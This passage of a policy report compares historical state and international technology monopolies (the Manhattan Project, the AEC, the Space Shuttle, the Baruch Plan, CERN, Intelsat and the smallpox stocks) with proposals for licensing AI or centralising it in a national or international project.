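| Remedies | Exemptions for small firms, published criteria, deadlines, appeals | Random assignment of examiners, pooled funding, limits on moving to industry jobs, government testers |

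The airline board is the clearest case of a regulator blocking rivals, and the FAA is an example of the other failure. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they had expertise it lacked. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later blamed both Boeing and the agency's weak oversight. Adding more aircraft manufacturers would not by itself have fixed that oversight.

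A licensing law can fail by shutting out newcomers or by letting dangerous models through, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. If a regulator must approve any model it has not rejected within 60 days, incumbents cannot keep a newcomer waiting for years, but an understaffed agency may approve something dangerous. Strict qualifications for evaluators stop them from competing to offer the easiest test, but may leave so few evaluators that only the largest developers can book one. The law needs protections against both problems, and enough public money to run them.

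Some rules benefit a company and are still worth having. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals, came to support international limits on them when it was well placed to sell substitutes, and the resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol, still worked.

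The invented licensing rule that costs customers $12 billion a year could likewise be worth the money compared with having no rule. If an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion in damage, the rule would break even by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.12 percentage points. But suppose a version with exemptions for small firms would provide nine-tenths of the safety without raising prices. The stricter version would then cost $12 billion a year for the last tenth, and would be worth choosing only if it lowered the yearly risk by at least 1.2 percentage points in total.

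A company's self-interest is therefore a reason to examine the details of its proposal and to look for a version that would serve the public equally well while benefiting the company less. Independent evaluation, which Anthropic has called for, would be worth having no matter who proposed it. But assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a pooled fund would be better than letting laboratories choose and pay evaluators who certify themselves, because it would make the evaluations more trustworthy without making it harder for new firms to compete.

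## What state technology monopolies delivered and cost

A government that feared capture could own a technology outright instead of licensing private firms to develop it. The United States did this with atomic energy during the Second World War because it feared an enemy. In the 1970s, hoping to save money, it decided to launch nearly all its satellites on one government spacecraft, the Space Shuttle. Both monopolies proved hard to undo.

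### The Manhattan Project

In 1942 American officials feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb, and British calculations had convinced them that one was feasible. The Army took over the research and put General Leslie Groves in charge, though universities and companies did much of the work under contract. The project tested a bomb in July 1945. No country has since built its first bomb faster, as the historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

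Building the atomic bomb quickly was expensive. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $2 billion, five times the estimate President Roosevelt had approved. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand. About 80% of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

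Almost nobody outside the project could question any of this. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The money came first from the president's discretionary funds and later from general Army accounts. The War Department's Patterson (1945) recorded that he and General George Marshall had explained the Army money to legislators in closed sessions and off the record. According to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, only seven or eight members of Congress knew about an $800 million appropriation for the bomb. Officials turned away others who asked, including then-Senator Harry Truman.

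A fivefold overrun does not prove waste, since nobody had built a bomb before. Secrecy also had a purpose, because an open debate might have alerted Germany. But Wellerstein argues that it also hid a change in the project's aim, which was at first to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own. As the work advanced, the project's leaders came to assume they would use the weapon whether or not the enemy had one, and the target shifted to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy on the bomb, and nobody in power took scientists in Chicago seriously when they tried to start a discussion about using it.

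### How much time secrecy bought

The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against Congress than against Soviet spies. Steven Aftergood (2014) of the Federation of American Scientists reports that the project investigated more than 1,500 leaks. Yet *Why spy?* (Wellerstein 2015) reports that its security officers caught no spies at Los Alamos. An internal history written in 1944 claimed that prompt action had stopped any serious espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, used the same design.

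David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, provides the best evidence on timing. He concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Spies therefore saved it about two or three years, and perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven. Wellerstein is less willing to give a number, because Soviet scientists independently repeated the work that the spies had described. The delay caused by the secrecy that actually existed is harder to estimate, but it was probably shorter than two years, since the spies had passed on much of the most useful information.

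Lack of uranium was a more serious obstacle to the Soviet bomb program than lack of ideas. Gordin writes that Groves had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says the Soviet government did not know in August 1945 where it would get uranium. A mission it had sent to Germany that May found 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, which by one account saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. American troops had removed another 1,000 tons from territory due to become part of the Soviet zone. But uranium was scarce only because few people had looked for it. Large deposits turned up in East Germany in 1946, and by 1951 some 300,000 people were prospecting and mining for the Soviet program.

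For most of the war, the Soviet leaders did not treat the bomb as urgent, even though they knew about the American project. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Stalin ordered a crash program two weeks after Hiroshima. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if Truman had told him about the American one in advance, because he saw the American monopoly itself as dangerous. The United States gained little from the monopoly. It had only nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and Fuchs had told Moscow how few there were.

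Secrecy may have done less to delay Germany's wartime nuclear program than is claimed. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement suggesting that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, while German physicists got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. This has long been the best case for withholding a scientific finding. But EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* describes a new study of wartime reports, which finds that both sides were still using wrong figures for carbon in 1942 and that pure graphite was hard to obtain. Germany also never committed the money or people needed for a bomb.

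Meanwhile, secrecy made it harder for Americans to judge how long their monopoly would last. Gordin collected these forecasts of the first Soviet bomb:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 1951 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
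| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953 |

All of the predictions of when the Soviets would build an atomic bomb were too late, and people with more access to secrets tended to be further off. Groves correctly expected uranium and industry to hold the Soviets back most, but he underestimated how hard Stalin would drive a ruined economy to overcome these limits. Because Groves's control of uranium was secret, few people could warn him that it might not last.

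### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the war, the U.S. Congress transferred the project to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and wrote its monopoly into law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the AEC ownership of all fissile material in the country and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It also cancelled, with compensation, patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and required inventors to report their discoveries.

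The act's secrecy rules went further than any earlier American law. They covered all data on making weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. An idea could therefore be secret from the moment someone had it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it.

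Congress placed some checks on the commission. To make weapons, the commission needed the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. It had to supply enough material for widespread independent research and refuse commercial licences that would foster a private monopoly. A joint committee of both houses oversaw it. But the committee was a weaker check than it looked, because it did much of its work in private and became one of atomic energy's keenest supporters.

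The monopoly harmed people who had little power to object. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the AEC injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, almost none of whom knew what it was. In April 1947, an AEC memo told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might cause public outrage or lawsuits. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, lost his security clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Because the government controlled all secret work in the field, he could not take his expertise to a competitor.

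Excluding Britain also led to another nuclear program. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the exchange of information. Britain then developed a bomb alone and tested it in October 1952. Allies left out of an American AI project might likewise start their own, particularly if they had helped build the technology.

In 1954 Congress opened part of the monopoly by letting private companies own reactors and use some of the secret data under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. The AEC now had to both promote a nuclear industry and decide whether the industry's reactors were safe. In 1956 its safety advisers said they did not have enough information to be confident about a reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC issued the construction permit and did not publish their report. Part of the reactor's fuel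 melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

By the early 1970s the AEC's own engineers were publicly disputing its claims about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research, promotion and weapons to a separate agency. This ended a conflict of interest that had lasted 20 years. The weapons monopoly continues today, and it has a good record on the danger Congress feared most, since no private group in the United States has ever built or stolen a nuclear weapon.

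### One vehicle for every launch

The space historian John Logsdon says in *Last Chapter Opens For Space Shuttle Born Of Compromise* that NASA "had to promise more than it could achieve" to win approval for the Space Shuttle. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of the program, recounts that an adviser named Clauser predicted in 1969 that the average citizen could afford a trip to the Moon within about a decade. The White House approved the Shuttle in 1972 but capped its development budget at about $5 billion. To stay under the cap, NASA added solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop but more expensive to operate.

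The promised savings depended on frequent flights, because most of the Shuttle's costs were fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet cost $2.4 billion a year to maintain and each flight added $50 million. The average cost per flight would be $150 million with 24 flights a year, but about $317 million with nine. Every satellite launched on another rocket made the Shuttle look more expensive, so the government moved civil, commercial and military payloads onto it. The Heritage Foundation's *What Next for NASA* describes how NASA stopped buying expendable rockets, which fly only once, and shut down their production lines.

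The Air Force warned that a single Shuttle accident could leave the military unable to reach orbit, and it asked for a separate rocket. NASA resisted, but in 1985 the Air Force won approval to buy ten. The Shuttle flew nine times that year, more than in any previous year, and NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. On the night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the booster joints from working. Their managers overruled them. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

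The Shuttle did not fly again for 32 months, according to a history published by NASA. The consequences differed for each group of users:

- NASA had planned to launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter in May 1986 and the Hubble telescope that autumn. Galileo left in October 1989 and Hubble in April 1990.
- Commercial satellite owners lost their place for good. In August 1986 President Reagan took the Shuttle out of the business of launching ordinary commercial satellites. Many customers turned to Europe's Ariane, which was itself out of service from May 1986 until September 1987.
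- The military had a few older Titan rockets left, but one exploded in April 1986. Satellites for the Global Positioning System (GPS) had to wait for a new rocket, which first flew in February 1989.

More money could not quickly restore launch capacity. The Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986) estimated that new expendable rockets would take 24 to 36 months to bring into service, about as long as the Shuttle's grounding. Congress raised the Air Force's order from ten rockets to 23 and paid for a new medium-sized launcher. In December 1986 a presidential directive replaced the single-vehicle policy with a mixed fleet. The National Academies' *Upgrading the Space Shuttle* (1999) confirms that NASA then phased out most commercial and defence payloads.

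Shuttle crews later repaired Hubble and assembled much of the International Space Station, but getting rid of the alternatives to the Shuttle was a policy mistake. Unlike the Manhattan Project, NASA had a public budget and had to defend its plans at open hearings, yet this did not prevent the mistake. NASA ran the Shuttle and also had a large say in whether competing rockets would survive, a conflict of interest much like the AEC's. Openness did make correction faster after the accident. A public commission explained what had happened within five months, and the launch policy changed within a year.

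### What carries over to AI

In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that an atomic bomb has one use whereas AGI would have countless, and that secret, military development would destroy public trust and encourage a race with China. They would rather copy the Apollo program, which was civilian and public. Their objection to secrecy is sound, but openness would not remove the other dangers of a monopoly. For example, NASA, which ran Apollo, later made American access to space depend on one vehicle.

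Because private companies lead AI development, the Manhattan Project is a poor model for starting a government AI project. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb plants, and most of the Americans who knew how to build a bomb had worked for it. Today the government would have to take over companies worth trillions of dollars and persuade their staff to stay. It also could not hide the project. Cynthia Kelly, founder of the Atomic Heritage Foundation, says in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* that keeping Congress and the press in the dark on that scale would be impossible today. But a government could still conceal what its best model could do, and that would be enough to repeat past mistakes about purpose and risk that only a handful of people were able to question.

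AI's commercial uses make the compromise of 1954 difficult to copy. Congress could let companies run reactors because only a few percent of the fuel for most power stations is the kind of uranium needed for a bomb, and enriching it further takes a large plant. AI has no such physical barrier. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so a company licensed to sell the harmless uses also has the dangerous capabilities. A state could not monopolize only those capabilities unless someone found a way to train models without them.

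Fuchs could describe the bomb but could not hand over any plutonium, so the Soviet Union still had to build an entire industry. A thief who copied a model's weights would need no such industry, and the theft would immediately erase the project's whole lead, whether six months or three years. The history of the Soviet bomb therefore gives no reason to expect a similar delay after a theft of weights. It is also a reason not to trust a secretive project's belief that nothing has been stolen.

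Chips are a closer parallel to uranium. Control of uranium did slow the Soviet program, and advanced chips are much harder to replace than ore because a rival cannot mine them. This is a point in favour of compute pooling and export controls. However, the Soviet Union looked for new uranium supplies as soon as it understood what was at stake, and a state determined to develop AI can also look for algorithms that need fewer chips.

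The loss of alternatives to the Shuttle is more relevant to AI than the length of its grounding. Engineers had to redesign a booster, whereas an AI developer could restore an older model within hours, and Anthropic's customers were without Fable 5 for less than three weeks. But if a national project turned out to be unsafe or corrupt, restoring competition would require new laboratories with their own chips, experienced staff and customers. American rocket makers needed two to three years to resume production, even with proven designs. A government that merged its AI laboratories could reduce this danger by keeping at least one independent team able to train a frontier model, but it would have to pay for that team every year, even in years when it seemed unnecessary.

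## What international technology ventures achieved and who controlled them

Governments can also own or restrict a powerful technology together, so that no one country has a monopoly. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority for atomic energy, but it never came into being. European states founded a shared physics laboratory, CERN, in 1954. In 1964 the United States and its allies created Intelsat to own a worldwide satellite network. After vaccination had wiped out smallpox, nearly every laboratory that held the virus gave it up. These ventures differed in what members pooled or surrendered and in who could block a decision.

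### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal began as a report by consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors alone could never stop countries from using national atomic programs to build bombs. They proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations under licence, but anyone other than the authority who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed.

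According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it more hawkish. He left more of the mining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect. Gromyko would consider enforcement measures only afterwards, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history.

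The loudest dispute was over the veto. Each of the five great powers could block action in the UN Security Council, so the Soviet Union could have shielded itself from punishment. Baruch insisted that violators should not be able to use a veto to protect themselves, while Soviet officials expected the United States and its allies to dominate any body without one. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with critics at the time who said the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and the other countries would not need a vote to start one. But Baruch had told Americans that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

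Inspection was a more serious obstacle. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called it the basic issue in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and accused Gromyko of obscuring it. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet program. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both sides.

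The Soviet position moved a little. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A scientific adviser had warned a few weeks earlier that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, so the change may have been mostly for show. Stalin's crash program to build a bomb continued throughout the negotiations.

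The two governments also disagreed about who should take the first risk. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after a system of control was working. But one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

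Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan had three stages and a 20% chance of collapsing after each of the first two. The Soviet Union would reveal its secrets in the first stage, but the plan would have only a 64% chance of reaching the third, when the United States would give up its bombs. Gromyko's proposed sequence would have shifted the risk to the Americans, who would have disarmed within months and hoped that inspection followed. Almost any sequence is unequal when one side is well ahead, so negotiators would face the same difficulty if the United States had a large lead in AI.

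In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin wanted his own bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have changed the result.

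Without an agreement, several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for at least threatening war. But the public was tired of fighting, and the military had few bombs and poor intelligence about Soviet plants. A government that expected a rival's AI project to gain a decisive lead might also be tempted to use or threaten force, and it might know much better where the rival's data centres were.

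The plan would have carried risks even if it had succeeded. The authority would have had the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that it could stay ahead of anyone who cheated. Its plants would also have been in individual countries, and Baruch warned that a country that seized one might build a bomb within 12 months. If an AI project spread its data centres across several countries, a host could likewise seize one and might be able to use the model immediately.

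### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN to study the particles that make up matter. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income but have equal votes on its council.

In 1968 Britain, one of CERN's largest contributors, declined to help build the next big accelerator. Other members kept planning without it, and Britain rejoined the project before the council approved construction in 1971. Members can also leave CERN altogether, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983.

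CERN did what its founders hoped it would do. In 1959 it switched on a new accelerator, which briefly gave Europe the most powerful one in the world. Its physicists discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there, and in 1993 CERN gave the software away.

Control of the field also shifted toward CERN. Even without a ban on rivals, the high cost of colliders was enough to leave the world with one leading laboratory. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger American collider after the country had spent about $2 billion on it. The United States then contributed $531 million to CERN's Large Hadron Collider without becoming a member.

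Several features of particle physics made this cooperation easier. The discoveries have little direct military or commercial value, so members lose almost nothing by publishing them. The machines cost more than most European countries would pay alone, and no country had to close a national industry to build them. An accelerator is also impossible to steal, unlike an AI model. A member that left with every design and measurement would still have to build its own tunnel and magnets. A "CERN for AI" would also be expensive enough to give countries a reason to share the cost, but it would have few of the other advantages.

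One practice from the Large Hadron Collider would transfer well to a single AI project. Separate teams designed and run the collider's two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, and each team searched for the Higgs boson independently and found it. An AI project could likewise pay two teams to test the same model by different methods and keep their results separate until both had finished. This would catch some errors that one team would miss, but not a mistake in the model's training method, which both teams would have to accept.

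### Intelsat

Intelsat sold a commercial service that also had strategic value, so it is a closer parallel to AI than CERN is. President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in 1961, partly to win influence in poor countries during the Cold War. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), officials expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served mainly rich countries.

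In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States in the system. Telephone companies and other carriers could own half its shares, and the public could own the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. The government first hoped to make separate deals with foreign countries, but the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organization.

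The members signed interim terms in August 1964. Each invested money and held votes in proportion to its expected use of the satellites. HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0% of the votes (Forethought says 60.1%), Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Later members together could take at most 17%, and every founder's share would shrink proportionally, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6%.

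Because a simple majority would have let the United States decide everything, the treaty required more than that for 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite. For these, the United States needed the support of partners with another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. But if the committee could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, equal to the initial combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. If the United States and those three countries wanted such a decision, European governments could delay it but not block it.

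Comsat had more influence than its share of the votes alone gave it. It held the American votes, managed the system and supplied the chairman of the governing committee. In *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, Pelton (2025) recalls an early dispute over a satellite that NASA needed for its crewed missions. The Swiss representative objected that building it would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. The chairman, a Comsat vice president, persuaded the committee to build NASA's first. Forethought notes that most decisions were unanimous, but members may have seen little point in voting against a partner that was certain to win.

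The members also protected Intelsat from competition. They had committed themselves to a single global system, and the interim terms did not allow regional ones. In 1965 the White House prohibited launches of rival communications satellites from the United States, when no other Western country had a rocket that could carry them. France and West Germany built their own satellite, Symphonie, and the United States launched it in 1974 on condition that they not use it commercially. This strengthened the European case for an independent rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Pelton traces Ariane to a different but compatible motive, the wish to sell launches to Intelsat.

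Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Pelton reports that the yearly charge for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 in the early 1980s. Consumer prices rose about 125% over the same period, so the cut after inflation was about 93%. Pelton worked for both Comsat and Intelsat and is proud of the record, but he acknowledges that Intelsat's owners, mostly national telephone monopolies, kept charging callers high prices and spent the savings on other services. An international AI project that sold its model cheaply to one approved company in each country could have the same result.

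American control declined roughly on schedule. The interim treaty required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, which the members hoped to have in force by 1970. These terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% regardless of how much the country used the system, ended Comsat's role as manager by 1979, and created a procedure for approving separate networks.

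Forethought says the United States had expected to lose influence. The country accepted this in exchange for a quick start and control of the early decisions, such as the choice of high-orbit satellites that poorer countries could use with cheaper ground stations. These terms suited the allies because American technology was certain to lose some of its lead. If an AI project's early lead grew instead, its partners might have less leverage when the terms were renegotiated than they had at the start. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to accept such terms.

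Competition eventually ended the arrangement. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. The new satellite companies complained that Intelsat's treaty status and its ownership by foreign telephone companies still kept them out of many markets. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, links the decision to privatize Intelsat to the competition that developed during the 1990s.

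Intelsat's pricing rules made it harder for the organization to compete. Under the permanent treaty, published as the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), every user paid the same rate for the same kind of service. When rivals forced prices down on busy routes between rich countries, Intelsat also had to cut them in poor countries, where it had few competitors. Rich members lost interest in supporting it, and it became a private company in 2001. Later owners loaded it with debt. The end of the legal monopoly did not stop it from buying its first American challenger, PanAmSat, in 2006. It later went bankrupt, and in July 2025 it became part of the Luxembourg company SES.

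### The last smallpox stocks

Smallpox is the closest precedent for restricting something dangerous to fewer holders purely for safety. The main form of the disease killed about three in ten people who caught it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, after which the virus survived only in laboratories. About 75 laboratories had reported holding it in the mid-1970s, and the World Health Organization (WHO) was already asking them to destroy it or hand it over.

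An accident in England made this more urgent. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She died in September, her mother caught the disease but survived, and the head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a later court case cast doubt on this, and nobody has established the route. WHO inspectors had criticized the laboratory that May. It was due to close at the end of the year, and its staff were trying to finish their research first. A planned shutdown of AI laboratories would probably cause a similar rush before the deadline.

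By the end of 1983, only two declared collections of smallpox virus remained, at the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. WHO could not force laboratories to give up their stocks. It succeeded largely because most of them had little further use for the virus and keeping it risked a serious accident. By contrast, an AI company asked to give up its best model would lose its main source of income.

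Laboratories in Britain caused smallpox outbreaks in 1973 and 1978, and probably another in 1966. Nobody anywhere is known to have caught the disease since the 1978 outbreak, in Birmingham. Laboratories have also become safer in general, so concentration does not explain all of the improvement. But it had a direct safety benefit, because laboratories that no longer held the virus could not leak it.

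WHO sends teams to inspect both collections every two years, and a WHO committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus. The inspections cover only places that governments have declared. A former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, who defected in 1992, said it had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon, even though the Soviet Union had proposed the eradication campaign and was one of the two official custodians. In 1994 Russia moved its official collection to Vector, a Siberian laboratory that had taken part in the weapons work. Inspections can also miss samples that have been forgotten. In 2014 workers clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six vials labelled as smallpox, and at least two still held live virus.

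Two laboratories were supposed to hold the smallpox virus only temporarily. A WHO committee recommended destroying the stocks in 1986, and WHO later set a deadline of the end of 1993, which it postponed to June 1999 and then to 2002. In 2002 the World Health Assembly, where every member state has one vote, allowed the two countries holding the virus to keep it for research without a fixed end date. Later assemblies repeated that the stocks should eventually be destroyed but could not agree when.

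Those who wanted the smallpox virus destroyed argued that an escape could restart the disease in a world where few people were still immune. Scientists had already sequenced its genome, so they could study much of it without live samples. Many governments also disliked letting only the United States and Russia keep the virus permanently. Those who wanted to keep it feared that a hostile state had hidden stocks, and said researchers needed the live virus to test drugs and vaccines. President Clinton had favoured destruction but changed his mind in 1999, after an expert panel reported that some of this research required live virus.

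The research helped produce tecovirimat, the first drug specifically for smallpox, which scientists tested against the live virus and American regulators approved in 2018. But new research goals also repeatedly became reasons to postpone destroying the virus samples. Each country had an equal vote in the assembly, but this gave other countries little leverage because only the American and Russian governments could destroy their samples, and each could point to the other's collection as a reason to wait.

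Meanwhile, the two-country monopoly became less secure. In a 2018 paper, Canadian scientists described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Even if the two governments guard or destroy the last smallpox samples, someone else might now be able to recreate the virus. An AI monopoly would face the same problem if training became cheap enough for outsiders to build the restricted model.

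### Who gave up control, and when

The ventures differ most in how much they asked of the strongest members:

| Venture | What the strongest members gave up | Who could block a major decision | What happened to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Nothing, because they never agreed | The Soviet Union, through its veto | The American monopoly ended in 1949 |
| CERN | Money, but no weapon or industry | No single member | More countries joined, and the United States became a contributor |
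| Intelsat | Sole American control of a technology the United States led | The United States, until 1973 | The American vote fell to 40% or less, and rivals entered |
| Smallpox stocks | Very little, because both countries kept their collections | In practice, either custodian | The same two countries still hold the stocks |

Governments shared control of a technology most readily when it gave them little power over one another. In 1946, nuclear weapons could decide a war, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would make the first concession. AGI could be as lucrative as satellites and as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so the success of CERN and Intelsat is weak evidence that the United States and China would share control of it. Intelsat suggests, though, that the United States might share some control with its allies.

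Intelsat and the smallpox stocks both began under temporary arrangements, but only Intelsat's was replaced by one that redistributed power. The deadlines alone do not explain the difference, since each arrangement continued until the members agreed to replace it. By the early 1970s, Intelsat's other members had growing technical ability, and the system depended on their traffic. The countries that wanted the smallpox stocks destroyed had nothing comparable to withhold. A promise to give up control of an AI project later would be more credible if the project's partners still held something it needed then, such as the equipment for making its next generation of chips.

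These cases are all famous, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments proposed 100 international technology ventures and 10 succeeded. If historians wrote about eight of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, a reader would find a success rate of 47% instead of 10%. Advocates can add to the bias by choosing examples that support the design they favor. The cases also aren't independent, because the United States and the Cold War shaped most of them. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed, so they study how officials reasoned and bargained instead of relying on the outcome.

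Some less famous ventures failed. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the campaign for international control of aviation between the 1920s and 1945 the next best parallel to the Baruch Plan, and it also failed. In the 1960s, several of CERN's members tried to build a satellite launcher called Europa. Britain made the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, so each country protected its own aerospace industry, and no one had full authority over the whole rocket. Europa never put a satellite into orbit. Many of the same governments were running CERN successfully at the time, so an unwillingness to cooperate cannot explain Europa's failure.

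## Rules meant to limit the power of a central project

American control of Intelsat shrank partly because the other members still had something the system needed. People who design central AI projects hope to build in similar limits from the start. Hadshar and Davidson, who have seen no convincing design, ask in their Forethought paper what would stop a project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". For any rule, the answer depends on who enforces it and what they could still do once the project was far stronger.

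### Confining the project to pre-training

One way to limit a central project's power is to restrict the work it does. A commenter in the forum discussion of the Forethought paper describes a project that would pre-train models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do only the further training those two jobs require. At least six private companies would adapt the models, sell access, and test each product for its intended use. American companies could not race to pre-train bigger models, but they would still compete on price and quality.

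The commenter would ban the project from everything else, including political lobbying and efforts to shape public opinion. It would be natural to ban investment too, since a project with large profits could otherwise buy its customers, its chip suppliers or a newspaper. The 1956 decree that kept Bell out of every business except telecommunications is a precedent, and a court could enforce a similar ban. The companies would help enforce it, because they would notice if the project started selling its own products and would have a commercial reason to complain.

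A ban on lobbying by the central project would be easier to enforce against political donations than against advice from its models. Auditors can trace donations, but if legislators routinely consulted the models, a slight bias in the answers could influence them more than any lobbyist could. The ban also would not limit a project powerful enough to ignore the courts, because such a project would not need to lobby.

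The larger weakness is that the commenter would let the project build AI agents that do AI research. The project could use them to get far ahead without selling anything or breaking the ban. The commenter admits that more work is needed to see whether anyone could reliably limit such a project's power.

Designers would also have to choose how the companies receive the models. If the companies get copies of the weights, they can keep using them even if the project turns hostile, but thieves have more places to steal them from. In the earlier invented example, a rival state had a 41% chance of stealing from at least one of five well-secured firms. If the companies instead adapt the models on the project's own servers, the weights are easier to protect, but the project can cut off any company at once.

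Two other designs would leave a larger number of capable developers in place. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, leaving others free to develop AI for uses such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether this is technically feasible, and it may be hard to keep a model that writes excellent software from doing AI research. A second commenter in the forum discussion favours a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which one coalition would train several AGIs at the same time on separate clusters of chips. The separate teams could check one another's systems, provided the coalition's leaders could not order them to stop.

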